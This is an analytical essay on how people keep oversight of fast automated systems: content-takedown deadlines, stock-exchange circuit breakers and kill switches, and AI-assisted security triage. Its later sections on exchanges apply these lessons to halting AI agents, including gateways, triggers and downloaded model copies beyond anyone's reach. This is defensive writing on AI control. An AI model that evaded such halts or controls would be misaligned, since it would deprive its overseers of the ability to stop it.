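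These results support fast removal, but a response deadline starts only when somebody reports the post. Truong and colleagues measured the time from publication to removal for content that platforms classified as illegal in 2024. The average was about six days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram and 286 on YouTube, whose cases were mostly about copyright. Since platforms say they usually respond to notices within a day, most of this delay apparently comes before anyone reports the content. If TikTok spent one of those six days on review, cutting that day to an hour would still leave the average post up for about five days, so finding posts sooner would shorten the delay far more.

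The models also leave out part of the harm to victims of image abuse. They count how many people see a post, but one view by the victim's employer may matter more than views by thousands of strangers, and someone who saves a picture can upload it again months later. A fast response therefore has value for these victims even when the picture has stopped spreading.

### Known images and judgments of context

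Once a person has decided that a picture is an unlawful intimate image, software can find copies of it with a hash, a digital fingerprint computed from the file. Having a second person review the same picture would add little and make victims wait longer. Ofcom told platforms to have hash matching or an equally effective alternative in place by 30 September 2026. Through StopNCII.org, people can create a hash on their own device without sharing the picture, so platforms can block it before anybody posts it.

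Of the two 48-hour laws, the American Act covers known identical copies, while the British one covers content that the platform identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". The British wording includes cropped or recoloured versions, but somebody has to decide how similar a copy must be to count. If the threshold is set loosely, the software might also remove a news report that shows a blurred version of the picture.

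Reviewing the first report is still useful, though less so than for a disputed political post. A picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so a platform mostly has to rely on the declaration of the person reporting it. But a reviewer can check whether the picture is intimate and whether the report plausibly comes from the person shown. Without these checks, somebody could use the procedure to remove an embarrassing but ordinary photograph. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, raised this objection to the Take It Down Act, saying the law lacked safeguards against bad-faith requests.

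It is too early to know whether this happens often. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the Act in May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. It sent its first warning letters to 12 sites that create fake nude images, because they apparently offered no way to request removal. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) is for victims whose requests went unanswered for 48 hours. Britain's law creates a faster complaints procedure for people who reported an image, but not for people whose posts a platform removed. So these official channels will probably produce better evidence of slow removals than of wrongful ones.

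Matching is a poor substitute for review when speech depends on context. Google says its software works best on material that breaks the rules in any context, and that algorithms cannot always tell terrorist propaganda from human rights footage. In May 2026, X promised to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content in the UK within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours (Ofcom, 2026). These targets limit how long X takes to reach a decision, so X can meet them by deciding that a post is lawful and leaving it up.

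## How do stock exchanges handle trading too fast for people to follow?

High-frequency trading firms use software that buys and sells in fractions of a second to profit from small price changes. The software can complete thousands of trades before a person notices anything wrong. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines such trading in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Over three ordinary days in May 2010, when high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in a given second, the price tended to rise in the next second and stay higher for the following 20 seconds. A human buyer who took several seconds to read the price and respond would usually have paid more.

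Nobody can approve each of these trades, so people set limits in advance and software enforces them. The best-known limit is a circuit breaker, an automatic halt that begins when a measure crosses a fixed threshold. It stops the software at once, before anyone knows what is wrong, and gives people time to find out. Takedown deadlines such as India's three-hour rule also require speed, but they limit the time people have to decide.

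### Checks, halts and human decisions

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to have controls that block certain orders before they reach an exchange. The controls cover orders with a mistaken price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset financial limit. If prices still move too far, trading halts automatically.

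| US control | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's check | An order breaks a limit on price, size or total exposure | The broker's software blocks the order |
| Price band for a single share | Trading sticks for 15 seconds at the edge of the band, usually 5% from the recent average price for a large company | Five-minute pause in that share |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt in all shares and share options |
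| Market-wide halt, level 2 | A 13% fall before 3:25 p.m. | Another 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | A 20% fall at any time | No more trading that day |

After a halt, each share's main exchange usually restarts trading with an auction, which collects orders and finds a price at which many of them match. People can also keep a market closed for longer. According to the law firm Sidley's guide *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), an exchange may suspend trading in a share under its own rules if it promptly gives the SEC its reasons, and the President can end a 90-day suspension. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at clearly mistaken prices.

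The EU's 2017 rules on algorithmic trading require each trading firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The function can't undo completed trades. The firm must also limit how many times a program can repeat a strategy, and a program that reaches the limit switches off until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff must monitor trading in real time, and the firm's software must alert them within five seconds of a problem, but the five-second deadline does not cover their response.

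### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to new software that Knight had been installing on eight servers since 27 July. A technician missed one server, which still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that tracked this. Before the market opened, Knight received 212 small customer orders that went to that server. Once trading began, the server kept trading on them without limit, completing about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

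Knight's staff could have found the fault before it cost the firm any money. From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the old code. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced that limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

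Technicians then looked for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running the old code as well.

Forty-five minutes was plenty of time to disconnect a server, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in an incident like this, including on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight's staff tried to understand the problem first, while the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. A rule to disconnect whenever the account passed its limit and nobody could immediately explain why would have required no diagnosis. The SEC also thought a second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight had days to do that check, so careful human review was feasible and valuable, but it had to happen before the software started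 trading.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading business had stronger automatic limits, and it needed them on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader did check the total, but a price feed was down and the software substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

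At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the warnings that could be overridden, and chose to override. A second pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders started to reach the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader had dealt with both pop-ups in 40 seconds at most.

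Limits that the trader couldn't override had already blocked $248 billion of the basket. Other automatic controls rejected another $7 billion and later suspended orders worth $163 billion, so software stopped about 94% of the basket. Because the algorithm also spread its sales over the day, only $1.4 billion had sold when the trader cancelled everything at 09:10:30, though that was still 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

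The trader had noticed something wrong at 09:07, then needed several attempts to cancel the orders. Nobody else at the firm caught the mistake sooner. The desk responsible for watching these orders had handed over to colleagues at 08:48 because staff were on leave. The colleagues' screen showed 284 alerts about oversized orders, but they didn't escalate them. While the market fell, they called trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. Another monitoring team emailed these colleagues about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

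No order could leave until the trader approved it, and the FCA describes no deadline that forced a quick answer. Yet the trader approved the orders without meaningful review. The design of the warnings made this more likely, because most concerned individual orders and the one about the basket's total showed that total as unavailable. The trader's response to the second pop-up is harder to excuse, because it displayed a figure more than 3,000 times too large.

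The FCA concluded that a fixed limit on the value of a whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, but the London desk had none. The two British regulators fined Citigroup a combined £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

Automatic limits still depend on people to set them well. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistake. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

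### Five seconds in May 2010

A firm's own limits can stop its mistakes, but not a market fall to which many firms' programs contribute. On 6 May 2010, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. According to a report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, the fund's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

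That instruction could lead the program to sell faster as a result of its own sales. If 10,000 contracts traded in a minute, it would aim to sell 900 in the next, and if volume rose to 100,000, it would aim to sell 9,000. High-frequency traders bought some of the program's contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* recounts. Each of these trades added to the volume, so the program sold faster, although no new long-term buyers had arrived. During the worst half hour, volume was ten times its average level, according to *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee* from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of high-frequency traders and similar intermediaries did not exceed 6,000 contracts, too few to absorb sales on this scale.

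The program started at 2:32 p.m. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused the E-mini for five seconds to stop a chain of automatic sell orders from pushing the price down further. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

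A five-second pause is too short for anyone to work out why a market is falling. This one probably helped by letting buy orders accumulate, many of them from other programs. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with leading to the recovery. The timing supports this, and FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, though far fewer orders than usual were waiting. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery didn't depend on anyone finding the cause and switching it off. Still, one pause is limited evidence, because prices had fallen far enough that buyers might soon have returned without it.

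Individual shares had no such shared pause. Many trading firms' own safety limits made their programs stop trading, and people had to decide whether it was safe to return. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed many of the buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, including some at a penny a share.

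Exchanges cancelled these trades afterwards, but the official report, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned From the Flash Crash*, warns that firms may be less willing to trade when they don't know which trades exchanges will cancel. For example, a firm that buys a share at a very low price and sells another to balance the risk could have the first trade cancelled but still be held to the second. CME Group therefore called for uniform cancellation standards set in advance.

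### When the pauses got in the way

Regulators responded to the 2010 crash with the price bands for single shares. These bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses on 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in markets around the world. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mainly funds that hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

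Such a fund should cost about as much as the shares it holds. Traders keep the two prices close by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but that morning they often couldn't. The TRADE describes staff at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opening its market manually as they tried to make sense of unpredictable prices. Nearly half of the shares in the funds had not started trading when the exchange opened. The funds were already trading, but buyers had no reliable way to tell what the funds were worth. Some fell far below the value of their holdings, as the SEC's chair acknowledged in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

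Each pause gave people five minutes, which was evidently often too short to establish a lasting price, since the affected funds paused more than three times each on average. While a fund was paused, traders also couldn't use its current price to value related funds. Human judgment was part of the difficulty in this case, because NYSE staff took time to open shares carefully while software was already trading the funds that held them.

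The delayed openings and pauses don't fully explain the extreme price swings. A fund that follows large Nasdaq-listed companies had them too, although all Nasdaq shares opened on time. The SEC also blamed orders to sell at any available price, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Still, the episode suggests that a halt gives people less useful time if it stops only one part of a connected system.

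### Four market-wide halts in March 2020

A market-wide halt is meant to avoid that problem by stopping trading in all shares at once. US exchanges introduced these halts in 1988, after the crash of the previous October. The thresholds in use since 2012 were first reached in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and industry advisers, shows that on 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened.

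Staff at the exchanges could anticipate each halt. The NYSE opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached the threshold, and kept it open until every share was trading again. But nobody on the call had to decide whether the fall was large enough to stop trading. Software sent out the halt messages, and trading stopped in more than 9,000 shares.

One important step did depend on people. CME did not receive the data feed that carried the halt messages, so its staff stopped trading in share-index futures by hand after hearing the announcement on the call. This took about a minute each time, and around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. A minute is quick for a person, but Knight's faulty software traded at a rate of almost 90,000 trades a minute. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts.

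Each 15-minute halt gave investors time to read the news and change their orders. All S&P 500 stocks were trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended. Some firms were unsure at first how different exchanges would handle orders during a halt, but this was less of a problem once they had been through one.

The first-level trading halt is designed to give people time, but it has become shorter as machines have become faster. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the SEC order in the Federal Register that made the current rules permanent, recounts their history. The halt lasted an hour in 1988, half an hour from 1996 (an hour again for most of the day from 1998), and 15 minutes from 2012, when the SEC wanted the rules to suit high-speed electronic trading.

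### Do halts calm markets?

The exchanges found that prices swung less after the March 2020 trading halts, and concluded that the halts had calmed prices without causing harm. The SEC agreed that there was no sign of harm but called the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left almost no earlier trading for comparison. Prices also normally swing most at the start of the day, so they might have settled without a halt.

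Other research mildly favours the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares trading around the four halts and finds that prices varied more just after trading resumed, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. DerivSource reports that the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group with an interest in the result, found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts.

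A halt doesn't always stop prices from falling. The first market-wide halt, on 27 October 1997, began when US shares were down about 4.5% and lasted 30 minutes. Prices fell again when trading resumed, and a second halt followed when shares were down about 7%. Investors who have a good reason to sell may become more certain of it during a halt.

Critics also argue that a circuit breaker can speed up the fall it is supposed to stop. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, and their sales bring the halt closer. In 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended raising the first threshold from 7% to 10%, citing evidence from China that selling increased as prices approached a 7% limit. The exchanges replied with counterexamples from March 2020. On 11 March, the S&P 500's fall stopped at 6.07%, short of the 7% threshold. On 16 March, the index kept falling after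 the first halt, to 12.18% below the previous close, but didn't reach the second threshold at 13%.

These examples show that a fall near a threshold doesn't have to continue, but they are weak evidence that nobody rushed to sell. The index could have stopped at 6.07% and still fallen faster than it would have without the rule. The length of the halt is a better reason to doubt that the Chinese experience applies to the US. China's 7% threshold ended trading for the day, whereas the American one stops it for 15 minutes. Investors have much more reason to hurry if they might be unable to sell until the next day. A short halt therefore probably causes less of a rush, though it also gives people less time to think.

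### Longer hours and new kinds of trader

Exchanges still regularly use automatic trading pauses. Interactive Brokers describes several in CME's share-index futures on 9 April 2025, when news that the US would suspend new tariffs sent prices sharply up. Pauses can be useful whether prices are rising or falling.

Longer trading hours make human supervision harder. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade 23 hours each weekday, and the NYSE and Nasdaq have also announced plans for much longer hours. The market-wide halts were designed for the normal trading day, and the system that triggers them starts tracking the S&P 500 at 9:30 a.m. Index futures have price limits overnight, but a firm that trades all night also needs someone on duty who can recognise a fault and disconnect a program. Even when Citigroup made its mistake, during the daytime, the usual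 monitoring desk was away.

AI agents that trade will face the same basic controls as other software, because brokers have to check orders whatever produced them. A less familiar risk is that many agents built on the same few models might react to news in the same way. Each order could then pass its broker's checks while the market fell sharply. A market-wide halt could pause trading even if no one knew that AI was involved.

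### How far the comparison with AI goes

Exchanges are an attractive model for controlling other fast software, and they give writers of AI rules an example of a provisional stop. But exchanges have several advantages that many AI systems lack.

Automatic trading halts need a measurable trigger. Software recalculates the S&P 500 every second, so it can detect a 7% fall and halt trading without anyone having to interpret the fall. Some AI activity is just as easy to count, such as the money an agent spends or the files it deletes. A social media company could also pause automatic removals if they suddenly reached ten times their normal rate. That might catch a faulty update within minutes, but it would not catch the wrongful removal of a single political joke. No simple number shows whether the joke is lawful or whether an AI system's advice is misleading.

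Exchanges also control the place where trades happen. A trading program can keep sending orders during a halt, but it can't complete a trade if the exchange stops matching them. The events of 2010 and 2015 show that even markets have trouble when one part stops and another carries on. An AI model, by contrast, can run on many companies' computers, and if its developer has published it for download, nobody may know where all the copies are. The comparison with exchanges works better for an AI agent that can act only through one gateway, such as a company's payment system, because the company can close the gateway even if the agent keeps running.

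A trade is also easier to reverse than most other actions. Cancelling an options trade puts the buyer and seller roughly back where they started, provided neither has acted on it since. But a company can't recall a confidential file that an AI agent has emailed to a stranger. Halting the agent afterwards can prevent further emails, but it can't undo the harm from the first. Exchanges don't always cancel mistaken trades, either, and Knight was left with most of those its software made.

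Stopping trading also does relatively little harm. Most investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, whereas a hospital that relies on AI to monitor patients needs somebody to take over immediately if the system is stopped. If nothing can replace an essential service during a halt, staff will be reluctant to order one, and an automatic halt could itself cause harm.

The exchanges' practice drills are easier for an AI company to copy. The networks that distribute US share prices test the market-wide halt four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two of the tests. An AI company could rehearse disconnecting a system, and would learn whether its staff know when they are allowed to do it.

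## Who decides when a cyberattack unfolds in minutes?

A security team can disconnect a computer almost as fast as an exchange can halt trading in a share, but it seldom has a trigger as clear as a 7% fall. A strange sign-in at night might come from an intruder or from an employee on a business trip. Most of the time pressure in security work comes from attackers, so if decisions pass from people to software there too, legal deadlines can't be the only reason.

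### One alert, from detection to recovery

Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors their computers and user accounts for signs of attack and responds to them. Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a hospital's monitoring software raises an alert because a payroll clerk's laptop has connected to a server the clerk never uses.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually decides |
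|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software raises an alert | Software, using rules that people set earlier |
| Triage | The alert is closed or passed on for investigation | A junior analyst, or increasingly software |
| First containment | The laptop loses its network connection and the clerk's account is locked | Often software |
| Investigation | The team finds out whether the intruder reached other machines | A senior analyst |
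| Wider containment | The hospital shuts down the payroll server or patient records | The manager responsible for that system |
| Recovery | Staff rebuild machines, restore data and reconnect them | Security staff and managers |

Triage may be the most important of these decisions, although the least experienced people often make it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may receive no further review. An analyst who wrongly escalates the clerk's alert takes up some of a colleague's time, but one who wrongly closes it leaves the intruder free to carry on.

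Containment means isolating an account, machine or network so that an attack can't spread. If software isolates a clerk's laptop at 2:11 a.m. and an analyst opens the case at 2:25, the review comes after the act, as it does when a platform removes a post and waits for an appeal. But the isolation is provisional. Isolation tools usually leave one connection open to the security team, so the analyst can examine the laptop remotely and release it before the clerk wakes up.

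### More alerts than people can read

Tsegai and colleagues write that large security operations centres handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that only a negligible fraction turn out to be real break-ins. Many of the rest are triggered by harmless activity that correctly matched a broad rule. Reviewing 20,000 alerts at six minutes each would take 2,000 hours, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts. No organisation is likely to pay for that, so software closes many alerts and people hurry through others, even though no law sets a time limit for the review.

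*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents for triage, cites the US retailer Target as an example of what alert overload can lead to. In 2013, intruders stole about 40 million card numbers from Target. Bloomberg Businessweek later reported that the company's monitoring software had raised alerts in time, and that staff had switched off a function that would have deleted the malicious programs automatically. Keeping the final decision with a person is a reasonable policy, but it meant that the programs were not deleted when nobody acted on the alerts.

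*CORTEX* also cites a system called AACT that learns from analysts' past decisions, closes alerts it classifies as harmless and puts critical ones first. Turcotte and colleagues (2025) tested it in a working security operations center, where it cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. However, a system trained on analysts' decisions can also learn their mistakes.

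Analysts seem to use AI more cautiously. *REFINE* (2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues (2025) of 3,090 questions that 45 SOC analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help understanding alerts, such as what a command does, and made the decisions themselves. The study is good evidence of how people use a tool they can consult when they choose, but we can learn little from it about software that closes alerts before anyone sees them.

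Much of the research concerns software of that second kind. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 publications on AI that filters, ranks and groups alerts for analysts. Such a system can leave a person in charge of every investigation while determining which investigations take place.

### How well AI does triage

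Tsegai and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this first check. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents had to search the records for evidence, then close each alert or pass it to an analyst. Even the best of five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

One reason was that the agents treated an empty search as evidence that there was no attack. When their searches returned no records, four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Another reason was that asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but got 132 wrong that had been right.

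The researchers then designed a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to send it to an analyst. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the total, to analysts. Only about 12 of those were harmless.

Attacks are much rarer in practice than in this test, where they caused 18% of the alerts. Suppose a SOC receives 20,000 alerts a day, 20 of them real, and the system's error rates stay the same. It would pass about 254 alerts to analysts, 19 of them real. Reading these would take about 25 hours, compared with 2,000 for the full set, so automation would allow three or four analysts to examine each one properly. But more than nine in ten would still be false alarms, and people find it hard to stay alert through so many.

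The system would also close about four real attack alerts a week without anyone seeing them. An attack usually sets off several alerts, so missing one doesn't necessarily mean missing the attack. The test can't show how the system would handle the most serious stages, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an intruder's early scanning and only two came from the last stage.

### How fast intruders move

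Most figures on how fast intruders move come from companies that sell protection against them. The security company CrowdStrike reports that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they entered, down from about 48 the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, a competitor, put the average at 34 minutes and the fastest at four minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*.

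Although both companies profit from alarming numbers and count only the intrusions they saw, they found similar averages among different customers. If the average is about half an hour, a night-shift analyst who answers within ten minutes will often be in time, but a manager who has to be woken and briefed often won't.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports data from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, on cases where one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another. The median time before the hand-off was 22 seconds in 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations. The figure measures how quickly criminals cooperate, not how quickly a typical intruder takes over a network. The hand-off is often fast because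 the first group has prepared the second group's access in advance.

Mandiant also found that the median time before anyone noticed an intruder rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers. If a company takes two weeks to notice an intruder, removing a ten-minute approval step will hardly help. Automatic containment is valuable when software notices the intruder at the start.

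### Why software can isolate a laptop but not close a factory

Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes to answer. If waiting does more harm on average than a mistaken stop, software should act first. That is true when

pSL > (1 − p)W

- p is the chance that the alert is a real attack.
- S is the chance that the intruder spreads before the reviewer answers.
- L is the extra loss if that happens.
- W is the cost of a stop that turns out to be mistaken.

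If intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread and are equally likely to do so at any moment, S is about 40% for a 15-minute wait. Suppose L is $500,000. Wrongly isolating the clerk's laptop might cost $200 in lost work, so acting first is worthwhile even if only about one alert in 1,000 is real. Wrongly stopping a factory might cost $1 million, so software should act first only if the probability that the alert is real is above about 83%. The dollar figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the stop works and the reviewer is always right. Still, the comparison shows why companies commonly let software isolate a laptop or lock an account but usually require a manager's approval to shut down a production system.

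Much of the difference in W comes from how easily staff can undo an action. They can reconnect a laptop in minutes, but restarting a factory may take days, and a hospital can't undo a missed treatment. The same action can also do more harm in some places than in others. For example, disconnecting a laptop that displays a patient's heart rate is more dangerous than disconnecting one in the payroll office, which can stay offline until morning.

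*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a framework published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The framework considers an action's reach, impact, criticality and predictability as well as its reversibility. Reach matters because a mistake that does little harm on one laptop can do serious harm on thousands. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software misidentified an essential Windows file as a virus and quarantined it, which left computers at hospitals, companies and police forces restarting repeatedly. In January 2023, a faulty Microsoft Defender rule deleted program shortcuts from users' desktops and menus. In both cases, the software responded as designed, but to a false detection, and it repeated the mistake wherever the update arrived.

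### Patching deadlines

A patch is an update that fixes a flaw in software. Installing it quickly gives attackers less time to exploit the flaw, but the patch can break something, so careful organisations test it first. A legal deadline for patching can displace that testing.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Its 2021 directive normally gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix a newly catalogued flaw. On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced this with a directive whose deadlines range from three days to 60, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The length depends on four questions:

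- Can people reach the system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system or only partial control?

The three-day limit covers the most dangerous combinations. CISA (2026) gives attackers' speed as a reason for the change, since AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. The legal pressure on agencies is therefore partly a response to pressure from attackers. On a Tuesday in October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had until that Thursday to address flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites.

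Suppose an agency has 30 urgent patches and needs four hours to test each. It would need one and a half testers to finish in two working weeks, but five to finish in three working days. Bursts like this could become more common. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update.

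However, the directive protects judgment in two ways. It lets agencies put off fixing low-risk flaws, some of them until the system's next major upgrade, which frees staff to test the urgent patches. It also lets an agency change the deadline by reducing the danger, for example by taking the affected system off the internet. An agency that doubts a patch can disconnect the system and use the extra time to test the patch, if the public can do without the system for a while.

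CISA's recommended timetable also includes a good deal of human work. In the most urgent cases, staff decide within two hours whether the flaw needs a forensic check, a search for signs that somebody has already broken in. They preserve evidence before patching, analyse it on the second day, and report with recommendations by the end of the third. A rushed agency might otherwise skip this check, but a patch doesn't remove an intruder who broke in before it was applied.

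It is too early to say whether agencies test less under the new limits. Agencies didn't always meet the old limits, and the 2021 directive didn't penalise those that were late, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes. An agency that expects no penalty has little reason to install a patch it distrusts. Cloud companies that sell to the government may feel more pressure, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves their services, requires them to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

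### Breach reports

Breach-reporting deadlines are often shorter than patching deadlines but displace less judgment. Besides the GDPR's 72-hour limit, the main rules include:

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive, for essential and important services | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a month for a final report | Becoming aware of a significant incident |
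| EU financial-sector rules (DORA) | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware | Classifying the incident as major |
| US banking regulators' rule | 36 hours | Determining that a serious incident has occurred |
| US securities rules, for listed companies | Four business days | Deciding that the incident matters to investors |

A 2022 US law also directs CISA to write rules requiring critical infrastructure companies to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

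Three of the four deadlines in the table start to run once someone has reached a conclusion about the incident. A listed company must reach its conclusion "without unreasonable delay", but not within a fixed number of hours. The NIS2 early warning is due sooner, but the company has to state little more than whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident might affect other countries. It can correct both answers in the next report.

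The paperwork still takes time from the people handling the incident, and a bank that operates in several countries may have to file several different reports. Assigning the reports to someone else prevents most of this disruption, though a company with three IT staff may not have anyone else to assign.

A short reporting deadline can also lead companies to report too much. After the US securities rule took effect in December 2023, some companies reported incidents in the part of the form meant for significant ones before deciding whether theirs were significant. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to use a different part of the form instead. Such reports can confuse investors, but the company can clarify them later. European policy may be moving towards longer deadlines, since in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours.

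### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its security software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed couldn't stay on long enough to download a fix reliably, so staff had to repair many of them by hand.

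The update was a small data file that helped the software recognise new threats. It used 21 pieces of information where the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because of a separate fault. Earlier files hadn't caused crashes because they didn't use the 21st piece.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent these data files to everybody at once because they were meant to keep up with attackers. The outage is evidence of the harm that rapid release can cause. No law required that speed, so the outage also shows that a company may give up a useful check without a regulator's deadline.

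A person who read the file might have missed the mismatch, but a staged release almost certainly would have exposed it. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and somebody could have stopped the release. The other customers would have gone two hours without the new protection, which would be a real risk if attackers were using the new technique that morning, but a small one in most weeks. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they arrive.

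A three-day patching deadline allows time for the same precaution. An agency can install a patch on a few machines on the first day, watch them overnight and update the rest before the deadline.

### When waiting does the harm

The best argument for automation is that waiting is also a decision. If an intruder will reach the patient records in ten minutes and the manager needs twenty to answer, requiring the manager's approval lets the intruder reach them. The manager is formally in charge but can't change the outcome, and review is meaningful only if the reviewer can. People have more control if they decide beforehand which machines the software may isolate.

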